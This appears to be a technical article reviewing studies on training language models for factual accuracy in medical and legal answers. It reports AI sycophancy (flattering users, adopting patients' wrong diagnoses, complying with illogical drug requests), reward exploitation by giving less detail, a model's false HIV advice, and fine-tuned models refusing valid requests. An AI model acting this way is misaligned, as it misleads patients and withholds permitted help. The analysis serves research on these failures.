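If an answer has $k$ true claims out of $n$, adding a claim that is true with probability $q$ gives an expected share of

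$$\frac{k+q}{n+1}$$

which is higher than $k/n$ only if $q > k/n$. A claim is therefore worth adding only if it is more reliable than the answer already is on average. Nothing can improve the four-claim answer, not even a warning that the model is 99% sure of.

Subtracting the number of false claims from the number of true ones would favour the longer answer, 6 to 4. The shorter answer would again rank higher if the penalty for a false claim were more than twice the reward for a true one.

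The number of true claims rose slightly in Tian and colleagues' medical test of Wikipedia-scored pairs, but it fell when Gu and colleagues asked their model for biographies. The average biography went from 16.8 true facts to 12.2 and from 31.6 false facts to 15.2, while the share of true facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Most readers would probably accept that trade-off in a biography, but in discharge instructions, whether it was acceptable would depend on which true facts were lost.

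Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to exploit a reward for accuracy, because the model keeps producing new answers and can drift towards whatever scores well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can do this by giving less detail. To counter this, one baseline reward in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adds terms for detail and relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both the share of an answer's claims that are true and the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, known as recall.

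### X-ray reports that mention examinations the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, so their reports often include phrases such as "unchanged" and "has worsened". A model trained on these reports copies the phrases even when it has no earlier image, and so invents a comparison.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, built answer pairs from 19,806 real chest X-ray reports. They used the original reports as the rejected answers and had GPT-4 remove comparisons with earlier exams to produce the preferred ones. For example, GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". It deleted lines that were uninformative without the earlier image, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". These made up 11% of all lines.

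Since most lines in a pair are identical, the researchers tried giving the lines that GPT-4 did not change a weight $\gamma$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 in the DPO loss. They also trained a copy of the model by SFT on the edited reports. RadGraph-F1 (higher is better) and RadCliQ (lower is better) automatically measure clinical agreement with the radiologist's report. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident compared the models' reports on 33 studies with the originals, without knowing which model had written each report.

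| Model | Lines per report citing an earlier exam | RadGraph-F1 | RadCliQ | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.34 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.34 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.42 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Banerjee and colleagues say clinical accuracy was maintained, which is fair for $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ when compared with the starting model. A team that tracked only invented references would have chosen the setting that removed the most, but that setting also had the most major errors, in 28 of 33 reports compared with 21 for the starting model. A difference of seven reports is too small to be conclusive, but RadGraph-F1 also fell significantly at that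 setting.

SFT gave the most accurate reports by both automatic measures but removed almost none of the references. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that suppressing the behaviour requires the DPO loss, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation. GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references, so the edited reports still had about 1.17 such lines each. A model that imitated them would write about as many, and the SFT model wrote 1.28. Incomplete editing affects DPO less because it learns from the contrast with the originals, which had nearly three such lines per report. SFT on properly cleaned reports might also have worked, as might SFT followed by DPO, but the study tested neither.

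Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, use this study as their example of DPO, which they describe as optimising a model on expert preferences. However, no expert ranked the reports here. Radiologists helped to list the telltale words, and GPT-4 did the remaining work. That was enough to address a fault that is easy to define, but it did not help with other errors. Even the best model in the table made a clinically significant mistake in about 60% of its reports.

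### Checking cited statutes

A legal citation is easier to check than most medical claims, because the statute has an official text. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law for their paper *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. The civil questions came mainly from a law firm's telephone and online enquiries, and the criminal ones from court judgments.

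The main measure compares each statute quoted in an answer with the provision closest in meaning in a statute database. The quotation counts as correct only if the law's name, the article number and the content all match. Three lawyers checked 100 cases, and their majority verdict matched the program's result in 98. GPT-4-turbo separately scores the truthfulness of the advice. This score is more lenient, since advice that the reference statute neither supports nor contradicts still gets 6 out of 10.

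For training, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write answers to about 12,000 existing legal questions. They looked up the nearest real provision for each statute it cited and had it revise the answer accordingly. Another 3,900 questions and answers started from a given provision. After SFT on this material came three rounds of preference training on hard samples:

1. The current model answers the training questions, and its answers become the rejected ones. The preferred answers are those from the SFT data.
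2. The program drops every question that the model answered without a false statute and in terms close enough to the preferred answer.
3. The model trains on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss plus cross-entropy on the preferred answer, which applies when the rejected answer misquotes a statute.

The cross-entropy term is there because users want statutes quoted word for word. Razin and colleagues showed that DPO alone can make the preferred text less likely.

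| Training | GLM4-9B, correct statutes | GLM4-9B, truthfulness | Qwen2-7B, correct statutes | Qwen2-7B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 8.52 | 7.5% | 8.57 |
| SFT | 26.9% | 8.77 | 24.2% | 8.59 |
| SFT, then DPO | 28.7% | 9.04 | 24.7% | 8.83 |
| SFT, then SimPO (a variant of DPO) | 31.4% | 9.07 | 28.5% | 8.72 |
| SFT, then hard-sample training | 38.4% | 9.08 | 27.4% | 9.18 |

GPT-4o, a much larger general model of the time, quoted 16.0% of statutes correctly but had the highest truthfulness score (9.30), so knowing the wording of a provision and giving sound advice are evidently different skills.

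Most of the improvement in quoting statutes came from SFT, as expected for a task that amounts to memorising text. Hard-sample training added 11 points for GLM4 but only 3 for Qwen2, where SimPO did slightly better. GLM4's score fell to 28.5% without hard-sample selection and to 32.9% without the cross-entropy term. The best model still got more than 60% of its quoted statutes wrong.

The preferred answers came from outside the model, an approach that had backfired in *FLAME*. Hu and colleagues may have avoided the same problem by first running SFT on those answers, so that the model had already begun to learn the statutes in them.

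### Omissions, old sources and other jurisdictions

A claim checker assesses only the claims an answer makes, so it can miss important omissions. If a man with chest pain asks about antacids, an answer can be accurate in every line but fail to tell him to call an ambulance. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025) counts missing essential information as a separate fault in biomedical answers, alongside faulty reasoning, wrong attribution and needless refusal. Its DPO-trained model did better than the original and SFT versions on most of these faults. But finding an omission requires first establishing what the answer should contain, and Wikipedia doesn't provide that for a particular patient.

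Some statements also cannot be looked up, such as claims about the patient in question. The claim-extraction prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) separates these from claims about medicine, which a source can confirm. It also excludes disclaimers, pleasantries and generic advice to consult a clinician. This is sensible for counting factual errors, but in a training score it would mean that advice to consult a clinician earned nothing.

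Sources also go out of date. If a guideline changes but the reference article doesn't, the checker marks the new recommendation as unsupported and DPO trains the model to give the old one. Confidence scoring is more vulnerable to this problem because the pretraining text contains years of the old advice. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, uses a program to search authoritative sources during training and label each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The third label lets a developer treat missing evidence differently from contrary evidence. However, the search keeps the model current only until training ends.

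A legal chatbot that looks up the statute for each question could keep up with every amendment. Hu and colleagues gave several models a retrieval system, but they report only how closely the answers resembled the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't show which approach quotes the law more accurately.

Jurisdiction can cause a similar error even when every source is current. A tenant in Scotland might be given a notice period quoted accurately from an English statute. If the database held both countries' laws, the name, number and content would all match, and the program would pass the citation. Confidence scoring can instead give a correct claim a low score. If the question doesn't name the country, and ten of 20 sampled answers give the English period and ten the Scottish one, a correct claim scores only 0.5. A checker for legal or medical advice would have to establish the place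 and date before choosing its source. When the user hasn't given the place, it may be better for the chatbot to ask for it than to answer.

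## Patient conversations in which the comforting answer is preferred

Tian, Banerjee, Hu and their colleagues all built preference pairs to remove false statements. But the DPO loss depends only on which answer is labelled as preferred, so training turns the model away from whatever the labellers disliked, whether that was an error, a curt tone or an unwelcome diagnosis.

### Doctors' replies as the rejected answers

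In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) wanted a chatbot that comforts worried patients while answering their medical questions. They started from roughly 100,000 online consultations on HealthCareMagic, the website whose replies Shi and colleagues screened for safety. Doctors on such sites often answer briefly and without emotional tone. In one example, a patient asks why an ear still hurts years after a ruptured eardrum has supposedly healed. The doctor replies that an eardrum heals the way cut skin does, which doesn't answer the question.

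Tsai and Chen used language models to rewrite the consultations. Llama 3.1 made the doctor's reply more empathetic in about 60,000 of them. GPT-4o mini rewrote both the patient's question and the doctor's reply in about 50,000 others. The question had to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the reply had to soothe that emotion while keeping the original information.

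The second set supplied the preference data, with the soothing rewrite as the preferred answer and the doctor's reply as the rejected one. Nobody had judged the doctor's reply to be wrong. If the rewriting worked as intended, both answers contained the same medical information, and the model learned only about style from the pair. If a rewrite dropped a warning, training also favoured the omission, and Tsai and Chen don't report checking for such omissions. A soothing rewrite that faithfully preserves unsafe advice is just as unsafe as the original.

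They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in three ways: SFT on the soothing replies, DPO on the pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses the same labels but doesn't need paired answers. They also tried each method after a first round of SFT on the empathetic replies. They took the test questions from another website, iCliniq, and rewrote them in GPT-4o mini's style too.

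A language model trained to recognise emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the answers were. Tsai and Chen measured medical knowledge by counting the words that an answer shared with the doctor's reply or with its soothing rewrite. They used BLEU-1, which counts single words, and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.

| Model | Comfort, average | BLEU-1, doctor's reply | ROUGE-2, doctor's reply | BLEU-1, soothing rewrite |
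|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 12.8 | 0.02 | 17.6 |
| Original, prompted to comfort | 0.64 | 12.3 | 0.02 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 0.02 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 0.01 | 37.7 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 0.02 | 44.5 |
| Empathetic SFT, then DPO | 0.65 | 17.6 | 0.02 | 26.7 |

DPO gave the most comforting answers, but a prompt achieved most of the same gain without any training. KTO scored slightly below the prompt.

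### Was the medical knowledge preserved?

Tsai and Chen's measurements can't establish their conclusion that the models kept the ability to give accurate answers. In a 60-word reply, changing a paracetamol dose from "15" to "150" would lower BLEU-1 by less than two points. The rise in BLEU-1 after training may largely reflect common words and a length closer to that of the reference replies, since ROUGE-2 didn't improve.

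The researchers also used another language model, Qwen2.5, to pick the most knowledgeable answer. It tended to pick answers from models that had gone through the first round of empathetic SFT, although that round had lowered the BLEU-1 score for DPO from 23.8 to 17.6. An answer can seem knowledgeable and still be wrong, and the paper reports no check by doctors.

The sample answers are not encouraging. One patient was terrified of HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over the past three months. The DPO model told the patient it was proud of them and offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, but these drugs can prevent infection only if started within about three days of exposure. The SFT model recommended an HIV test, although the patient had already reported several, and wrote that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV". None of the three models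 explained what the negative tests meant, which might have comforted the patient most.

Another patient had burning feet and asked whether doctors could test for nerve damage and reverse it. The SFT model suggested a neurologist, an MRI scan and two possible drugs. The DPO model's answer included a promise to "work together to find a solution" but named no condition, test or drug. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that DPO sometimes led to comfort in place of information.

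A larger experiment used similar rewriting but checked the answers for accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. On medical exam questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals'. The average increase across four sets of questions was 7.4 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

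Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. All but one of the warm models, a small one, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

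This experiment used no rejected answers, so the damage doesn't require preference training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and softened truths often go together in human writing, and that fine-tuning on one may strengthen the other. They created artificial questions by adding a sentence about feelings or beliefs to a factual query, and they caution that the effect could be smaller in deployed systems.

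### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please or agree with the user.

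OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the added signal.

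A new signal can have this effect even if nobody lowers the score for correctness. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while an agreeable but wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.45. If the weight on correctness drops to 0.3 and the weight on approval rises to 0.7, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.63 to 0.58.

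OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measured much the same thing as the new reward, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the reward was at fault. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

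OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination and sycophancy, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is only a partial remedy for medical advice, because a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured about a slow-growing cancer may remain satisfied for a long time.

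### Agreeing with a patient who is wrong

Newer models still defer to patients who are wrong. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding clinical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their top diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative. In another 19.5%, they switched to a third diagnosis.

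The table shows four of the models. Gemma is a general model from Google, and MedGemma is a medically fine-tuned model built on the same base.

| Model | Changed diagnosis when the patient's belief was plausible | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost on exam cases, plausible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 points |
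| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 points |

Medical fine-tuning evidently can make a model more resistant to patients' suggestions, though MedGemma still accepted an invented disease in a quarter of conversations. The models also changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time when patients voiced mild doubt without proposing a diagnosis of their own. A doctor might reasonably reconsider after such an objection, but these patients gave no new reason to do so.

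The cases contained more clinical detail than most patients would give, and Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. They didn't compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show how much the training contributed, but they cite earlier research in which preference models rewarded sycophantic answers.

This agreement isn't always due to a lack of knowledge. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 such requests. These are older models, but the result shows that a test of medical knowledge can miss the problem.

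After plain supervised fine-tuning on 300 illogical requests, each paired with a clear refusal, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on new illogical requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. However, they then complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests, respectively. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, but a patient whose sensible question was refused would still have had no answer.

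### What lay raters can judge

Rewarding comforting answers can still be reasonable. A frightened patient may not take in a blunt answer, and a clear explanation makes instructions easier to follow. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers, and that the evidence leaned towards better clarity and understanding, provided the information was accurate. In the eardrum example, the chatbot's longer answer was kinder than the doctor's and also more informative, because it explained that scar tissue can cause pain.

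Lay people notice many errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, and a confident or tentative tone made little difference. The share of participants who disagreed that the bad advice was accurate was 76.5% for heartburn and 71.3% for a child's fever, but only 41.7% each for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision. The researchers decided which answers were accurate themselves, without a clinician.

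These percentages matter if such ratings are used to train a reward model. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer about chest pain with a soothing, wrong one. If the 41.7% who object to the error choose the correct answer and everyone else chooses the soothing one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. If the undecided raters split evenly instead, 57% of raters choose the correct answer. For heartburn, a majority chooses the correct answer under either assumption.

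Specialist mistakes are probably harder to spot than these. Many parents, like the caregivers Alqahtani and colleagues surveyed, could not be expected to recognise a wrong dose. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople rated answers from doctors and from AI. In the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.06 for trustworthiness and doctors' answers scored 3.85, a difference that was not significant.

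Comforting answers can sometimes harm patients. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* considers a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A chatbot that soothes the patient while treating the threat as real may reinforce the fear that therapy is meant to correct, though the patient would probably still rate that answer positively.

### Rewarding tone and correctness separately

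Expert raters can catch errors that patients can't see, but they are expensive, disagree with one another, and may also favour a well-written answer. Developers can make better use of experts' time by asking doctors or lawyers only whether an answer was right, and asking patients whether it was clear and kind.

The training data then needs to keep judgements of tone and accuracy separate. In Tsai and Chen's pairs, the preferred answer was always the soothing one, so tone alone distinguished it from the rejected answer. A developer could add pairs in which both answers are equally soothing but one contains an error, and pairs in which a plain, correct answer is preferred to a soothing, wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't tested either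 approach.

Even with separate scores, adding them together allows enough comfort to make up for an error, as in the example with user approval. A constraint prevents this. If $s(x,y)$ is the comfort score of an answer and $e(x,y)$ is 1 when the answer contains a serious error and 0 otherwise, training can aim for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[e(x,y)] \le \varepsilon$$

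where $\varepsilon$ might be the error rate of the model before it learned to comfort anyone. In practice, the program trains on the reward $s - \lambda e$ and keeps raising $\lambda$ for as long as the error rate exceeds the limit. The penalty for an error thus grows until comfort can no longer outweigh it.

A model could stay within a limit on its average error rate while becoming less accurate with people who are sad or insistent, if it also became more accurate on calm, simple questions. Since the warm models did worst with sad users, a developer would need a separate limit for conversations with them. The error score must also count missing information, or the DPO model's reply about burning feet would pass.

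## Infertility treatment planning, where a higher reward did not bring better doctors' ratings

A reward can omit something users need, even if everything it scores is worth scoring. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan infertility treatment. The reward scored four decisions in the plan but none of the reasoning behind them. They report that the training made the model more accurate but that doctors preferred the version from before the training, which they call the alignment paradox. Their data support a weaker claim, because accuracy hardly changed and most of the preference came from one of the two doctors.

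### The records and the four methods

The researchers used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, and kept 821 of them for the final test. Each prompt gives the woman's age, weight, hormone levels and years of infertility, along with her ultrasound report and medical history. The model has to explain its reasoning and then give five answers:

- the type of infertility (primary, secondary or other)
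- an initial diagnosis
- a treatment strategy
- a regimen of drugs to stimulate the ovaries
- the starting dose of gonadotropins, the hormones that make several eggs mature at once.

The strategies are 11 variants of three procedures. In standard in vitro fertilization (IVF), sperm fertilise the eggs in a dish. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), a technician injects a single sperm into each egg, mainly when the sperm are unlikely to fertilise the eggs without help. Preimplantation genetic testing checks the embryos before transfer.

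The hospital's doctors had recorded their decisions but not their full reasoning, so ChatGPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the reference answers, following six examples that two specialists had prepared.

All four methods used OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model with 8 billion parameters. The first was SFT on the reference answers. The second and third trained the SFT model further, one with DPO and the other with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), on 1,678 examples that over-represented rare cases and cases the SFT model had got wrong. The fourth left the SFT model unchanged and added written guidelines to the prompt, with an instruction to use them only when unsure.

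### Scoring a plan

For GRPO, a program compared four of the five answers with the patient's chart and computed

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}}$$

Each part scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, except the dose, which is scored by the size of the error. Clinics usually adjust this drug in steps of 25 international units (IU), so an error of up to 25 IU scores 1, an error of up to 50 IU scores 0.5, and a larger error scores 0.

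If the model gets the type and strategy right but the regimen wrong, and misses the dose by 40 IU, its reward is $0.2 + 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6$.

The reward gave no credit for the reasoning or the initial diagnosis. Liu and colleagues chose the weights on clinical grounds and did not test others. The reward also treats overdoses and underdoses alike, although overstimulating the ovaries can cause serious complications, and it penalises an error of 300 IU no more than one of 60 IU. A regimen scores zero if the hospital's doctor chose a different one, even if another specialist would have accepted it.

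### Five answers to one patient

GRPO doesn't use the reward directly. It samples several answers to the same prompt (five in this study) and computes how far each reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The quantity $A_i$ is called the advantage. In this invented group, answer C is the example above.

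| Answer | Type | Strategy | Regimen | Dose error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 10 IU | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | right | right | right | 80 IU | 0.8 | +0.71 |
| C | right | right | wrong | 40 IU | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | 20 IU | 0.4 | −0.71 |
| E | right | wrong | wrong | 90 IU | 0.2 | −1.41 |

Training makes A and B more likely and D and E less likely. It makes C neither more nor less likely, because C's score is exactly average. If the other four answers had scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, C would have had an advantage of −1.58.

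For each token $t$ of answer $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the program sampled it. With $T_i$ tokens in answer $i$, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\bigr)$$

minus a very small penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain, which limits how far one group can move the model. An older method, proximal policy optimization, gets its baseline from a second model about as large as the policy. GRPO needs only the group's average.

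If all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that patient. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends rewards with partial credit, which produce fewer ties. *Lingdan-V2* (2026), a model for traditional Chinese medicine, samples eight answers per prompt and resamples up to five times if their rewards are all equal.

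*CAPO* (2025) explains that a reward for the final outcome gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Training therefore changed the reasoning in the infertility plans even though the reward did not score it separately. If answer A contained an invented medical history, GRPO would reinforce that history as strongly as the correct dose. Over many groups, these effects roughly cancel for any part of the reasoning that does not affect the four decisions, so training does not consistently improve or worsen its quality.

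### A net gain of eleven decisions

The table gives results on the 821 test patients. For the initial diagnosis, a language model judged whether the answer included at least one of the charted diagnoses and whether it included all of them.

| | SFT | Guidelines in the prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
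| Regimen | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average dose error | 43.9 IU | 48.4 IU | 45.1 IU | 44.9 IU |
| Diagnosis, at least one | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Diagnosis, all | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |

GRPO got about 22 more strategies right than SFT but 11 more regimens wrong, and the two tied on infertility type, for a net gain of 11 out of 2,463 decisions. The difference in strategy could be due to chance, since its p-value rose from 0.020 to 0.118 after correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract cites GRPO's regimen accuracy and dose error as examples of its lead, but SFT did better on both.

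The reward barely rose on new patients. The three accuracies, weighted as they are in the reward, add up to 0.598 for SFT and 0.602 for GRPO, out of a possible 0.8. The remaining 0.2 depends on the dose. That part of the score can't be calculated from the average dose error, but the error was slightly worse after GRPO.

One reason may be that the model usually picked the same regimen whatever the patient's details. If 62% of patients had the most common of the 12 regimens, a model that always predicted it would have an accuracy of 62% and a macro F1 of 6.4%. The GRPO-trained model scored 62.4% and 6.9%. When all five sampled answers give the same regimen, they all gain or all lose the same 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the 0.3, so training gets no information about the regimen from those answers.

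For the treatment strategy, GRPO shifted the model towards standard IVF, the most common choice. The model correctly identified 443 of the 483 patients who had standard IVF, up from 418, but only 52 of the 96 who had standard ICSI, down from 61. Liu and colleagues point out that the records contained semen analyses only as free text within the medical history, which may have made ICSI harder to learn. The reward also favours this shift, because it counts every patient equally and the model got 25 more IVF cases right but only nine fewer ICSI cases. A clinic might not accept this, since eggs may fail to fertilise if a couple who need ICSI get IVF instead.

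Liu and colleagues also highlight a 20.9-point gain in F1 for patients who needed testing for a single-gene disorder. There were 16 such patients, and the model recognised three more of them than before.

### What happened when DPO ran for longer

Liu and colleagues trained the DPO model in the table for one pass through its training pairs. To check whether this was too little training, they also tried two passes, and up to ten with early stopping.

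| | One pass | Two passes | Up to ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Regimen | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average dose error | 45.1 IU | 55.5 IU | 58.5 IU |

The model was right for 12% of patients. Always answering "standard IVF" would have been right for 59%, so the model was not defaulting to the most common strategy. It may have stopped producing usable answers. The decline began during the first pass, which cut the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis by more than half.

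Too much training does not fully explain the result. Two passes at this batch size take fewer than 400 steps. In the exam-question runs that Savage and colleagues logged, models still separated right answers from wrong ones after 1,000 steps at a learning rate about three times higher.

The preference pairs are a more likely cause. The study's preprint, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), says that the reference answer was always preferred to the SFT model's own answer. But the examples included 300 for which the SFT model had got both the strategy and the regimen completely right. For these patients, DPO lowered the probability of a correct plan relative to much the same plan in different words. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two answers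 similarly, as it probably would here.

Other researchers have seen DPO models get worse with repeated passes. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred answers that became less likely during the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three.

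Pipano and colleagues start their explanation with the penalty for drift. DPO's derivation assumes that this penalty covers every possible answer, but they prove that the same loss follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the training pairs. For each of those answers, the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$, where the probability is unchanged. If some answer outside the pairs has a reward at least as high as both answers in a pair, the best policy under the narrower penalty cuts both, including the preferred one, to about 37% of their starting probability or less.

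Pipano and colleagues replaced $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. With this change, the model still won 51.0% of comparisons after four passes, which is much more stable than DPO but hardly better than no training.

Early stopping didn't prevent the problem in the infertility model because it relied on the loss for held-out answer pairs. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that such a loss can stay at zero while the probabilities of both answers collapse. Checking the model's treatment decisions after each training pass would have revealed the problem immediately.

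### What the two doctors preferred

Two specialists in reproductive medicine reviewed 100 test cases without knowing the source of each answer. Each case had three answers, one each from the SFT model, the GRPO model and the patient's chart. The reviewers picked the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of their judgements, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. The review did not include DPO or the guideline prompts.

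The specialists also scored the two models' answers from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the p-values reported in the journal article and the preprint, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| | SFT | GRPO | p, journal | p, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 | not significant |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.048 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 | 0.045 |

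The preprint and the journal article report the same ratings but test them differently. The preprint used t-tests, which assume equal steps between scores, and called the differences in reasoning and feasibility significant. The journal article used a rank-based test, which suits such scores better, and called SFT's ratings only "directionally higher". A difference of about 0.1 on a five-point scale is small whichever test is used.

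GRPO did slightly better than SFT on unsupported content, which the reviewers flagged in 15% of their judgements of GRPO's answers and 18.5% of their judgements of SFT's. Most of the 67 flags concerned harmless inventions, such as a breast cyst the patient didn't have, but on a second look the specialists classed ten of the flagged cases as potentially unsafe. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither model is ready for clinical use.

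### Is there a paradox?

Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. They gave the same score in 41% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 93.7%. Liu and colleagues argue that standard measures of agreement are misleading here because nearly all the scores were 3, 4 or 5. But two people who drew scores at random from the pooled ratings (14% threes, 62% fours and 24% fives) would match exactly about 46% of the time and come within one point about 93% of the time.

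They also differed over which answer was best. In head-to-head comparisons, one preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time. The other did so 54% of the time, which is compatible with no preference given 100 cases. The article reports a p-value below 0.001 for the combined preference, which is good evidence that at least one specialist preferred the SFT answers, but little evidence of what other specialists would prefer.

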